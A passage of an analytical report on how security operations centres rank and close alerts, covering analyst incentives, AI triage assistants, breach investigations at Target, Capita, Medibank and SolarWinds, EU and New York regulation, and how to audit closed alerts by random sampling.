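Thurner and colleagues recruited only people who had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe. They stopped recruiting when the last seven interviews produced no substantial new themes, so they had probably heard the main concerns of people like their participants. The interviews do not show how common over-reliance is or whether it has caused any breaches. The earliest interviews concern models that are now nearly two years old.

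### Severity, targets and staff metrics

An alert's severity can affect when analysts read it, and may also determine how quickly they must respond, whether they pass it on and how managers judge their work.

At the Eindhoven SOC, an escalation rule requires first-tier analysts to escalate any alert from a successful attack and to dismiss false positives, harmless scans, minor policy violations and failed attacks on internet-facing machines. The rule saves senior analysts from reading about thousands of hopeless attempts. But it also leaves the most junior analysts to decide whether an attack succeeded, and nobody else looks at the alert if they think the attack failed.

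Outside providers also have to consider their contracts. In the process that Kersten and colleagues tested in 2023, analysts are meant to check whether the customer's agreement covers the affected part of the network, and an alert from a guest network may get a lower priority. The terms of a contract can therefore change the ranking of alerts without any change to the software.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts at these providers tend to report too much because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. One engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alert with the customer. The evidence on fines is weaker, because the interviewee quoted was describing penalties for system downtime, not for missed attacks. Customers also push analysts to report less. A manager at another provider reviews past alerts with customers to find the noise, and described a typical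 response as "we sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't". The customer therefore helps decide what analysts will stop reporting, and may later be harmed by that decision.

Response-time targets could have a similar influence. Suppose a contract allows 30 minutes for a high-severity alert and a day for a low-severity one. An analyst who needs five minutes per alert can handle six high-severity alerts in time. If ten arrive together, the analyst can spend three minutes on each, miss the deadline for four, or find a reason to lower the severity of some. A strange-looking low-severity alert will have to wait. This describes only the incentives, because none of these studies measured how analysts respond to such targets.

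The evidence about counting tickets is somewhat better. Alahmadi and colleagues report that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, and cite fieldwork that Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues published in 2015. The think-aloud study shows why this is a poor measure. Its analysts took a median of four actions on a harmless alert and eight on an alert from a real attack. An analyst could therefore dismiss two harmless alerts in as many steps as it takes to recognise one attack, and get credit for two tickets instead of one.

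The same measure could change how analysts use an assistant such as the Companion. One analyst in that study said the Companion left time for "going more in depth on the ticket". If managers responded by raising the number of tickets they expected, analysts would lose that time. The researchers withheld the Companion's logs from the SOC's managers, so the analysts they observed knew that their use of it would not count for or against them.

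Sundaramurthy's team studied SOCs by working in them. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the team's explanation of burnout focuses on management, including how SOCs assess analysts' performance. Alahmadi and colleagues were more concerned with how exhausting it is to check one false alarm after another. Both causes could operate at once, since analysts with a ticket target have to clear each false alarm quickly. If the people Thurner's team interviewed are right that tired analysts accept a machine's answer more readily, burnout would also weaken human oversight of the ranking. But that link rests on practitioners' impressions, and none of these studies measured fatigue alongside errors.

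Staff turnover does clearer harm. Analysts at the Eindhoven SOC were interns who left after four to six months, and students at the university SOC stayed for one to two years. When analysts leave, the SOC loses unwritten knowledge of the kind that settled the 15 tunnel alerts. A new analyst will either investigate such alerts again or rely on the score.

Analysts might also manipulate their performance figures, for example by lowering an alert's severity to gain time or closing easy tickets to reach a quota. None of these studies reports a case, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people have little reason to admit it in an interview. Senior managers arranged access to the practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed, and several staff at one organisation were interviewed together. A SOC's own records would be better evidence. A cluster of severity downgrades shortly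 before a deadline would justify a closer look, though some of them might be honest corrections.

### Answering for a decision

Accountability includes a duty to explain, so it matters if analysts cannot say why they reached a verdict, even if they are usually right.

Weak explanations cause problems even before anything goes wrong. A second-tier analyst who receives an escalated alert with the reason "Suspected Botnet" learns nothing beyond the alert's title and has to restart the investigation. A manager reviewing closed tickets cannot tell a careful analyst from one who dismisses nearly everything, because both are usually right.

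The reason an analyst records for closing an alert matters most after a mistake. Suppose an analyst closes an alert and writes that the machine database lists the source as the company's vulnerability scanner. If the source turns out to be an intruder's machine, an investigator can check the database and may find that the entry was out of date. The person responsible for the database then has to explain the error. If the analyst wrote only that the traffic looked normal, investigators are likely to look no further than the analyst, whatever the analyst checked. A good explanation therefore protects the analyst as well as informing everyone else. This gives SOCs a reason to allow time for writing one, and Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular practice.

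An AI assistant can write fuller explanations than a hurried analyst, but its explanations are harder to interpret. When an analyst files a draft word for word, as the university's analysts did 35 times, the ticket contains a detailed justification under the analyst's name but does not show whether the analyst checked the reasoning or could have defended it. In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. They may have known something that removed the doubt, as with the students' tunnels, but unless they wrote that down, a later reader sees a confident conclusion and no sign that it had been questioned.

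One head of security interviewed by Thurner's team asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor is responsible when a model makes a mistake. At the university SOC, the analyst who closed the ticket signed the report and was formally responsible for it, even if they had no explanation to give.

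## Breach investigations and regulators' findings

After a serious breach, investigators often find in the victim's logs that security software raised an alert while there was still time to act. They can then ask who saw the alert, what priority it had and why nobody responded. Unlike experiments and interviews, these inquiries concern real attacks that caused damage, and some investigators can impose penalties. The evidence varies widely in quality, from summaries of press stories to records that a regulator forced a company to hand over.

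### Urgent alerts that waited

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of some 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. The US Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled a detailed public account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), from press reports and technical analyses. The thieves apparently got into the network with a refrigeration contractor's password, then installed software on the tills that copied card details. On 30 November they installed more malware on a server to send the stolen data out of the company.

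Target's FireEye detection software raised an urgent alert each time the thieves installed or updated this malware. An antivirus program had also detected malicious activity on the same server around 28 November. According to press reports, the first FireEye alert had the highest priority on FireEye's scale, and a monitoring team in Bangalore passed it to Target's SOC in Minneapolis. Scoring and initial triage had therefore worked, but Target's security team did not act. The company learned of the theft from the US Department of Justice on 12 December.

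The committee's staff suggest that analysts may have taken the alert for a false positive if the software often produced false positives. The alert had only a generic name, "malware.binary", which gave little information about the threat. In March 2023, some users of 3CX, a business phone application, mistook alerts about it for false positives after attackers had tampered with the official software.

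FireEye's product could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not enabled this. The caution is understandable, since deleting the wrong file might have stopped the tills in the busiest weeks of the year, but leaving the decision to staff only helps if they make one.

Data began leaving the company on 2 December, so the alerts of 30 November gave about two days' warning. In *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a press report that more alerts on 2 December also came before any card data left. The committee's timeline makes that doubtful. The malware sent data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the thieves updated it just before midnight, so the first batch had probably already gone.

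A British case is much better documented, because the regulator could demand the company's records. Capita administers pensions and provides other services for many organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, investigated an attack on it in 2023. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives times for each step:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
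| 08:00 | Detection software raises an alert with priority P2, or "high", the second of four levels |
| About 08:50 | The system notifies the SOC of a missed response target |
| 12:21 | The attacker logs in with an administrator's account |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Detection software finds QakBot, a malicious program, collecting passwords on the first computer |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC isolates that computer |
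| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out of the network |
| 31 March | The attacker deploys ransomware |

Capita took 58 hours and 7 minutes to respond to the alert, although it aimed to respond to 95 per cent of P2 alerts within an hour. The alert included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", identified the computer and referred the analyst to a written procedure. By the end of the attack, the intruder had taken records about 6.66 million people.

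Capita said its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. P2 alerts, which ranked near the top of the queue, had indeed reached about double their recent average. But the SOC had met the one-hour target for fewer than 30 per cent of P2 alerts in every month since November, and it did worse in December and January, when fewer alerts arrived. It often had only one analyst per shift, whereas the ICO considers three typical for a company of that size. No P1 alerts were open at the time, so more urgent work doesn't explain the delay.

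Capita also argued that the detection software had stopped the malicious process at once, and that the SOC had raised a ticket because it could not disconnect the laptop itself. The ICO found this hard to reconcile with Capita's earlier answers. In any case, the process had run long enough to download QakBot and Cobalt Strike, a remote-control tool that intruders often use.

The ICO concluded that isolating the laptop within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attack. The attacker took more than four hours to get the administrator's account, after which isolating one laptop was not enough. Under the written procedure, analysts had to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had done so. A SOC that measures only response times would record this ticket as resolved late, even though the attacker was still in the network.

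The *Concise Statement* (2024) of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, sets out allegations against the health insurer Medibank in a case now before the courts. In August 2022 an attacker stole the password of a contractor's employee and used it to log in to Medibank's network, which did not require a second proof of identity. On 24 and 25 August, detection software sent several alerts to a mailbox of the security operations team, where they may have waited nearly seven weeks. According to the Commissioner, neither Medibank nor its outside provider triaged or escalated the alerts properly.

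More alerts followed while the attacker copied about 520 gigabytes of data, including health claims. On 11 October Medibank's team triaged a high-severity alert about a different sign of the attack and called in outside investigators. Five days later, one of them noticed that large amounts of data had left the network.

These are allegations, and Medibank denies liability. The court ordered the company and the regulator to complete mediation by 30 September 2026, according to Medibank's *Financial results for year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). A judge has set a trial over the breach for October 2027 (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*). The legal news service MLex reports that the court is likely to hear the regulator's case together with a class action by customers.

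The Commissioner's statement does not explain why nobody escalated the August alerts. Reports by outside firms that investigated the attack might explain it, but Medibank has tried to keep such reports confidential as legal advice. One judge rejected that argument, and three appeal judges refused Medibank permission to appeal in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (Wigney, Lee and Hespe, 2026).

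### Priorities that may have been too low

Target's alert had the highest priority, so better scoring would not have helped. At Capita, the ICO thought the alert's P2 priority may have been too low. In its view, a properly configured product would have raised the alert to P1 as soon as it identified QakBot or Cobalt Strike.

The effect of upgrading the alert to P1 is harder to judge. Capita said that it had not linked the original file to QakBot when the alert appeared, and the timeline first records QakBot at 13:06 the next day. By then the attacker had held the administrator's account for almost 25 hours. An upgrade at that point would have come too late to confine the attack to one computer, but more than six days before the attacker took any data. No other P1 alerts were open, so this one would have gone to the front of the queue. It might still have waited, because the SOC was missing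 its targets at every priority level.

In the American case against SolarWinds, people decided what priority to give incidents. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing networks, learned in December 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code, known as Sunburst, in its updates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, later sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer. One of the SEC's claims concerned two earlier incidents involving customers.

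SolarWinds had a written plan for classifying incidents. Under the plan, a Level 2 or "moderate" incident had to go to the people who decided what the company should disclose, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains. Staff classified two incidents as Level 0, meaning undetermined, because they could not find the root cause of either. The SEC argued that both belonged at Level 2.

Whatever the right level was, the scale was flawed because it put incidents that nobody could explain at the bottom, where they were least likely to reach senior staff. Some of the AI agents tested on recorded alerts made a similar mistake when they dismissed an alert because a search had found nothing. A SOC could avoid this by keeping "unknown" separate from "low" and setting a date to re-examine the unknown cases.

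The SEC lost this claim in July 2024, when Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). He held that two misclassified incidents were not enough to show that the company's controls were deficient, writing that "errors happen without systemic deficiencies" (quoted in Society for Corporate Governance, 2024). The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) points out that when SolarWinds classified the incidents, it did not yet know about Sunburst or that the two were connected. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court has decided whether Level 0 was wrong.

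The Medibank case may eventually provide better evidence about scoring. The Commissioner gives a severity for the October alert that the team triaged, but not for the August alerts. If the August alerts had low scores, the case would show how a ranking can delay the discovery of an attack. If their scores were also high, Medibank's problem would look more like Target's.

No published investigation from 2025 or 2026 seems to trace a breach to software that ranked a real attack too low or closed its alert. The Capita case comes closest. Sophos reported two incidents that its AACT model had missed completely, but it found them through its own checks rather than a breach inquiry.

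The lack of cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Models that close alerts have spread only recently, and investigations take a long time. The ICO published its findings on Capita two and a half years after the attack. An investigator who doesn't ask for the list of closed alerts will also miss any that pointed to the breach.

This delay also affects what companies can learn from past cases. The Senate staff criticised Target for leaving automatic deletion off. The ICO criticised Capita because its software did not upgrade the alert, its SOC could not isolate a computer automatically, and its staff checked the status of incidents by hand. Both cases therefore support more automation. A case in which software wrongly closed an alert might support more human review, but no such case is public yet.

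### Whom the findings blame

| Case | Who had the alert or incident | Whom the document blames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A team in Bangalore, then the SOC in Minneapolis | Target, and the contractor whose password the thieves used | Public criticism |
| Capita | A SOC that often had one analyst per shift | Capita plc and its pensions subsidiary | Fines of £8 million and £6 million |
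| Medibank | Medibank's security team and an outside provider | Mainly Medibank | Case pending against Medibank |
| SolarWinds | The incident response team | SolarWinds and its chief information security officer | Judge dismissed the claim |

None of these documents blames a named first-tier analyst, which is some evidence against the worry that these analysts always take the blame. But a privacy regulator deals with organisations, so its findings would name a company whatever happened inside it. The documents don't record whether any of these companies disciplined their analysts.

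At Capita, at least, the ICO's inquiry extended to the people who decided how many alerts the SOC could handle. Senior managers already knew that the SOC was performing poorly. Staff had proposed improvements in September 2022, and the company approved the funding in January 2023, two months before the attack. The ICO treated the lone analyst as a sign of understaffing and held the parent company mainly responsible because it set security standards for the whole group.

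The £14 million in fines covers both the missed alert and Capita's failure, since 2018, to stop intruders moving between systems and gaining extra privileges. Capita's own security tests had revealed this weakness by August 2022. The ICO first proposed fines totalling £45 million, then reduced them after hearing Capita's arguments and reaching a settlement in which the company admitted the infringements.

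The Australian Information Commissioner criticises the triage done by Medibank's outside provider but has sued only Medibank in this case. The precautions that the Commissioner considers reasonable include regular checks of the first-level reviewers' work to catch both false positives and false negatives. A customer that never looks at the alerts its provider has dismissed would find it hard to show that it had made these checks.

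Capita's pensions subsidiary handled data on behalf of other organisations and lost records about 5.7 million people. The ICO fined the subsidiary separately, even though the parent company had more control over security. A provider can therefore also be liable, depending on the legal duties that apply to it.

Software vendors receive little blame in the four cases. The ICO cited a vendor's claim that users of its detection product could contain threats "with a single click" as evidence that Capita, which used the product, could have acted faster. Holding that claim against Capita is fair if Capita controlled the relevant settings. It would be less fair with a scoring model whose weights the customer can neither see nor change, and none of the cases tests who would be accountable for such a model.

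Boards are also largely absent from these cases. The Commissioner alleges that Medibank invested too little in security, and puts its cyber security budget at about A$1 million a year, when its annual revenue was around A$7 billion. Directors approve such spending priorities in many companies, but the allegation is against the company as a whole. The only individual in the table is SolarWinds' security chief, who was senior enough to know about the incidents.

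### What people could have known at the time

Investigators work back from a known breach to the alerts it set off, which analysts saw only as part of a queue. Suppose a SOC receives 50 top-priority alerts a day, and one real attack a year sets off five of them. Over the year the analysts face 18,250 alerts that look equally urgent, of which one in 3,650 matters. After the breach, the investigator knows which five to read and can easily conclude that the analysts should have known too. The press report that Schneier quotes calls Target's alerts "impossible to miss". Nobody can judge whether that is true without knowing how many other alerts had the same priority that week and how many of them were false, and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff did not have those figures.

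The ICO's case against Capita is stronger because much of it rests on evidence available before the outcome was known. Capita's system had already marked the alert as high priority. The company's monthly figures also showed that it was missing the target it had set itself by a wide margin, which a manager could have seen in February 2023. The ICO dated the failure from September 2022, more than six months before the attacker got in.

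Capita objected to being judged by an internal target that it had deliberately made ambitious. The objection has some merit, since a company may set easier targets if it expects a regulator to use them against it. The ICO partly answered the objection by looking at 16 other SOC services, whose targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. An easier target would therefore have stood out. But these were advertised targets, and Capita's own record shows that actual response times can be far from the target. The comparison shows that Capita's target was normal, but it doesn't establish whether its performance was unusually bad.

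Other parts of the ICO's reasoning rely more on hindsight. Capita more than doubled its analysts after the attack, and the ICO took this as proof that the company could have afforded them earlier. This alone is weak evidence, since a breach changes what a company is willing to pay for. The September 2022 proposal for more funding is better evidence, because it shows that people inside Capita had seen the need before the attack.

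The contrast with SolarWinds suggests that a long record is much more persuasive evidence of how a SOC works than a couple of mistakes. The SEC pointed to two decisions that looked wrong once everyone knew about Sunburst, while the ICO had months of figures covering every P2 alert, whether or not it turned out to matter. The outcomes are not directly comparable, because the two bodies were applying different laws.

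### The misses that nobody investigates

Capita's figures also suggest that many late responses never led to an inquiry. The ICO redacted the daily number of alerts, but if the SOC received ten P2 alerts a day, it answered more than 1,000 of them late between the start of November and the day of the attack. Only one became the subject of a penalty notice. Perhaps nearly all the others were harmless, or other controls stopped the attacks behind them, but some may have been real intrusions that nobody has noticed.

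We therefore cannot learn from breach reports how dangerous it is to leave an alert unread. That would require comparing SOCs that respond quickly with SOCs that respond slowly, including those that suffered no breach. If nine in ten SOCs regularly missed their response targets, nine in ten breach investigations would find missed targets even if delay made no difference. The sequence of events in a single case can still show that delay mattered, as it does fairly convincingly at Capita, but it cannot show how often this happens.

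The available cases are also unusual in that all four involve large organisations and heavily publicised attacks. In three of them, detection software raised an alert that investigators could later find in a log. An exclusion in a detection rule leaves no such trace, so an inquiry may conclude that the software detected nothing and never discover that a maintainer had switched off the relevant detection. Breaches that followed ignored alerts are therefore probably overrepresented in the case evidence, compared with breaches that followed suppressed ones.

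Settlements can also keep details out of the public record. If Medibank and the regulator settle before trial, the public may never learn what priority the August alerts had or who last looked at them. Capita settled, but the ICO still published a notice of more than 130 pages, with some passages redacted.

A SOC can get less biased evidence about itself without waiting for a breach by extending the random checks of closed alerts described earlier to alerts it answered late.

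## What the law requires, and the records that would meet it

Investigators can judge a SOC's decisions only if it kept records of them. In the EU, several laws affect what a SOC must record and who can demand an explanation. These laws matter to two groups whose interests partly conflict.

People harmed by a missed attack, such as patients whose health records were stolen, will want to know whether software raised an alert and who or what dismissed it. Employees whom the software wrongly flags may lose access to their accounts, and will want to know what their score was based on and how to challenge it. Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed attacks but flags more innocent employees.

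### Alert triage and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including a duty to allow human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this rule as amended to July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

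This would be demanding for an alert queue, because a vendor would at least have to let someone see the hidden alerts. Awareness of automation bias would probably help less. Analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial knew that the agent made mistakes and still missed many of the attacks it had cleared. This fits Green's broader finding that people rarely oversee algorithms well.

Article 14 probably won't apply to most alert triage, however. The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. But recital 55 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this exclusion to AI that helps to detect unauthorised access.

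The European Commission also gives examples from electricity grids. AI is high-risk if it looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions about load or shutdowns, but not if it watches the grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. A product that put both kinds of alert into one queue would no longer serve cybersecurity alone, and might qualify as high-risk. Even then, under the draft guidelines, the rules would cover it only at operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

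One objection to the exclusion is that an intruder who takes over a water plant can hurt people as badly as a broken pressure sensor can, and a low-ranked alert may be the only warning. A defender of the exclusion could reply that the EU regulates cybersecurity through other laws, and that extra approval steps might delay updates to defensive software. That reply is fair if those other laws cover how software selects alerts, but they do so only in part.

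Some alert selection falls outside the Act. Under recital 12, a system that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system, so neither a Sigma rule with its exclusions nor a fixed threshold on its own would count as one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a product intended only to provide automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function. It also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

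The guidelines may also change. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Neither version is binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

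### Scores for employees

Behavioural analytics could still be high-risk under another part of Annex III, which covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. The European Commission includes "employee risk profiling", which assesses how likely people are to follow workplace rules, but excludes systems that employers use solely to protect property and company assets. Software for detecting insider threats can fit both descriptions.

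Suppose an accountant's login is used on 14 machines overnight. The software gives the account a high score, and the SOC resets the password in case it was stolen. This use protects company assets, so the system is probably not high-risk. It probably is high-risk if the vendor also sells a monthly list of the riskiest employees for managers to use in appraisals.

Customers can change a system's status too. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, but under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A SOC that starts sending behavioural scores to the personnel department could therefore acquire obligations meant for a software company. The position is less clear when an investigation into a suspected account theft finds that the employee was responsible, and the company uses the evidence to discipline them.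 One such case probably wouldn't change the system's purpose, but routinely using evidence this way might.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) considers this restriction particularly relevant to monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring.

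The European Commission's *Employment* page describes something close to a ranked queue. Software gives job applicants a risk score, and those with high scores may drop down the list, or off it, before anyone reads their files. The Commission concludes that the score materially influences who gets the job, even though a person formally reviews the applications. This is the agenda-setting argument, which EU law takes into account when software ranks job applicants but mostly not when it ranks alerts.

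Tools that manage the analysts themselves could also be high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, software that allocates work by people's past speed or ratings is high-risk, while software that allocates it by availability or a required qualification is not. A SOC that uses AI to send the hardest alerts to the analysts with the best record may therefore be using a high-risk system, even if the model that ranks those alerts is exempt.

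Before using a high-risk system, an employer must tell workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A first-tier analyst who cannot change a threshold arguably lacks that authority.

Employees would gain a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by activeMind.legal, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right does not cover critical infrastructure systems. According to AlgoSoc, it matters only where data protection law does not already entitle the person to an explanation.

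### When a risk score locks someone out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to these scores. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

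In December 2023, the Court of Justice limited a defence that many organisations would use, that Article 22 doesn't affect them because a person makes the final decision. In that case (C-634/21), a lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

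The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

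Four versions of a lockout show how this might work in a SOC:

| What happens after a high risk score | Based solely on automation? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software locks the account, and the help desk restores it in 20 minutes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software locks the account for three weeks, and the employee loses pay | Yes | Yes | Probably |
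| An analyst approves the lockout because the score is high, and the employee loses pay | Arguably, after SCHUFA | Yes | Possibly |
| An analyst examines the logins, calls the employee and then decides | No | Yes | Probably not |

It is hard to tell from an analyst's approval how much the analyst relied on the software's score. Suppose analysts approved 196 of the 200 lockouts that the software recommended. A 98 per cent approval rate suggests that they rely heavily on the score, but it could also mean that the software is usually right and they checked every case. The SOC could tell the difference only if it had recorded what they looked at and why they agreed.

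It is also uncertain whether the ruling carries over to security vendors, because SCHUFA was a separate company making scores for its own business, while a vendor often processes data on the employer's behalf. In that case, the employer is probably responsible for both the score and the lockout. That removes the gap that worried the Court, but the employer must still answer for a calculation it may not understand.

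In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company says that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much to disclose. An employer that buys a score with secret weights should therefore confirm before signing that the vendor will help explain individual results.

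Recital 71 of the GDPR says that a law may authorise some automated decisions to keep a service secure and reliable. An employer relying on this reason still needs a law that authorises the decisions. Consent is a weak alternative because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

### Duties to find attacks

Article 22 of the GDPR does little for people harmed by a missed attack, because the software made a decision about an alert rather than about them. They have to rely on the GDPR's requirement that organisations protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and on the right to compensation if a violation harms them.

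The Court of Justice also ruled in December 2023, in a case about a breach at Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), that an organisation facing a claim for compensation has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. A successful attack does not by itself prove that they were inadequate. But if the organisation has no records showing how it chose a threshold or whether it ever tested one, that weakens its case.

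The NIS2 directive deals with security operations more directly. It covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy, banking and health. Their management bodies must approve security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must ensure that managers can be held liable for violations. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

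A board will not approve every threshold, and NIS2 does not require it to. If the board delegates the choice, there should be a record that traces the decision from the board to the SOC manager who entered the threshold. Without that record, the directors can say they approved only a general policy, and the manager can say the board approved the system.

More detailed rules, in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, apply to certain digital businesses, including cloud providers and companies that run SOCs for others. Several of them bear on alert selection:

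- Monitoring must be automated as far as is feasible, and must minimise both false positives and false negatives.
- Where appropriate, the organisation must set alarm thresholds, and it must respond to alarms in good time.
- Staff must assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance, and reassess them when new information appears.
- The organisation must keep logs for a period that it has defined, including logs from security tools where appropriate.

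These laws come closest to regulating a ranking when they require organisations to minimise false negatives. Taken literally, this duty conflicts with the duty to minimise false positives, so a sensible reading is that the organisation must choose a balance it can defend. The duty to reassess events also implies that the organisation should keep closed alerts, because it cannot reassess alerts it has deleted.

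NIS2 may also give organisations a reason to leave alerts unread. An organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If nobody has opened the alert, the organisation can argue that it was not yet aware. The duty to assess suspicious events discourages deliberate ignorance, but a regulator could enforce it only by finding out which alerts the organisation left unread.

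New York's financial regulator, under its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, requires a bank or insurer's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign an annual statement. They either certify that the company materially complied with the regulation or identify where it did not. The company must keep the supporting records for five years. NIS2 requires no such annual signature. New York's requirement gives two people a reason to ask for evidence before a breach, though they could sign without learning how many alerts the software closes. The regulation requires larger firms to collect their alerts centrally, but does not prescribe how to rank them.

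### Records that could answer the questions

None of these laws sets out the full list of records needed to explain why nobody acted on a particular alert. The following would cover most cases:

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Why the SOC should save it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Score, main inputs and model version | Why did this alert rank so low? | The model and its data change, so the SOC may be unable to recalculate the score |
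| Threshold, reason, date and approver | Who decided to hide alerts like this one? | A later setting may overwrite the old one |
| Alerts that software hid or closed | Was there any warning? | Analysts have no memory of alerts they never saw |
| Reason for closure, evidence checked, and whether a person or software closed it | Did anyone investigate? | People forget, and an analyst's name on a ticket does not prove that they checked it |
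| Exclusions, with author, reason and expiry date | Did a rule change prevent the alert? | Suppressed events never appear among the closed alerts |
| Results of audits and tests | Could managers have known about the problem? | Evidence gathered after a breach invites hindsight |

The SOC needs a record of the model version as well as its own data. Microsoft's priority score for Defender incidents depends partly on recent incidents at other organisations, so a customer that has kept all its own data still could not reproduce last year's score. For a language-model agent, the SOC also needs the agent's instructions and the results of its searches, because the same model can reach a different verdict when either changes.

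An expiry date on an exclusion requires someone to decide whether to renew it. If nobody does, ending the exclusion may suddenly give analysts many false alarms, but letting it continue means the date has no effect. One compromise is to restore the alerts for a small share of machines and see what appears.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for SOC reports, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Accountability, one of the three categories taken from the guidelines, covers the methods analysts used, their supporting evidence and the policies they followed, in enough detail for an outsider to review the work. The checklist would improve the explanations analysts write, but it applies only to alerts that somebody investigated. Hidden alerts have no report to check, so the software has to create their record.

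Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At two kilobytes each, records for 10,000 closed alerts a day would take up about 7.3 gigabytes a year. The underlying logs take up far more space, and the SOC may have to delete them sooner than the records.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The AI Act requires employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but investigations often take years. However, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and keeping years of behavioural scores would be intrusive even if nobody misused them. A SOC could keep thresholds, model versions and exclusions for a long time, because they contain little personal data, and delete individual employees' scores much earlier unless there is a dispute.

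Openness also has limits, because an intruder who knew the threshold and the exclusions could plan around them. The SOC could give a flagged employee the reasons for their own score and show the full settings only to a regulator, court or auditor. That can still be accountability in Bovens's sense.

### How much a clean sample proves

Records show which alerts the software closed, but not whether it was right to close them. To find out, people can review a random sample. Suppose a share p of closed alerts came from real attacks. The chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is

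(1 − p)^n.

If 1 per cent of closed alerts were attacks, a random sample of 300 would contain no attacks about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300). So if reviewers find no attacks in such a sample, the SOC can say with 95 per cent confidence that attacks make up no more than about 1 per cent of closures. For a sample of n alerts with no attacks, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

| Closed alerts reviewed, with no attacks found | Upper limit on attacks among closures | Misses still possible in 10,000 closures | Reading time at five minutes each |
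|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 hours |

If reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 300 closed alerts, a SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a day could still be missing as many as 100 alerts from attacks every day, or 1 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to one a day would take 30,000 reviews with no attacks found, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers find one attack in the first 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

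Even these limits can make the software look better than it is, because almost any filter will pass a small audit when successful attacks are rare. At the Illinois centre, about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. If software there closed alerts at random, a sample of 300 closed alerts would include none from a successful attack about 98 per cent of the time. A sample of 30,000 would include none about 10 per cent of the time.

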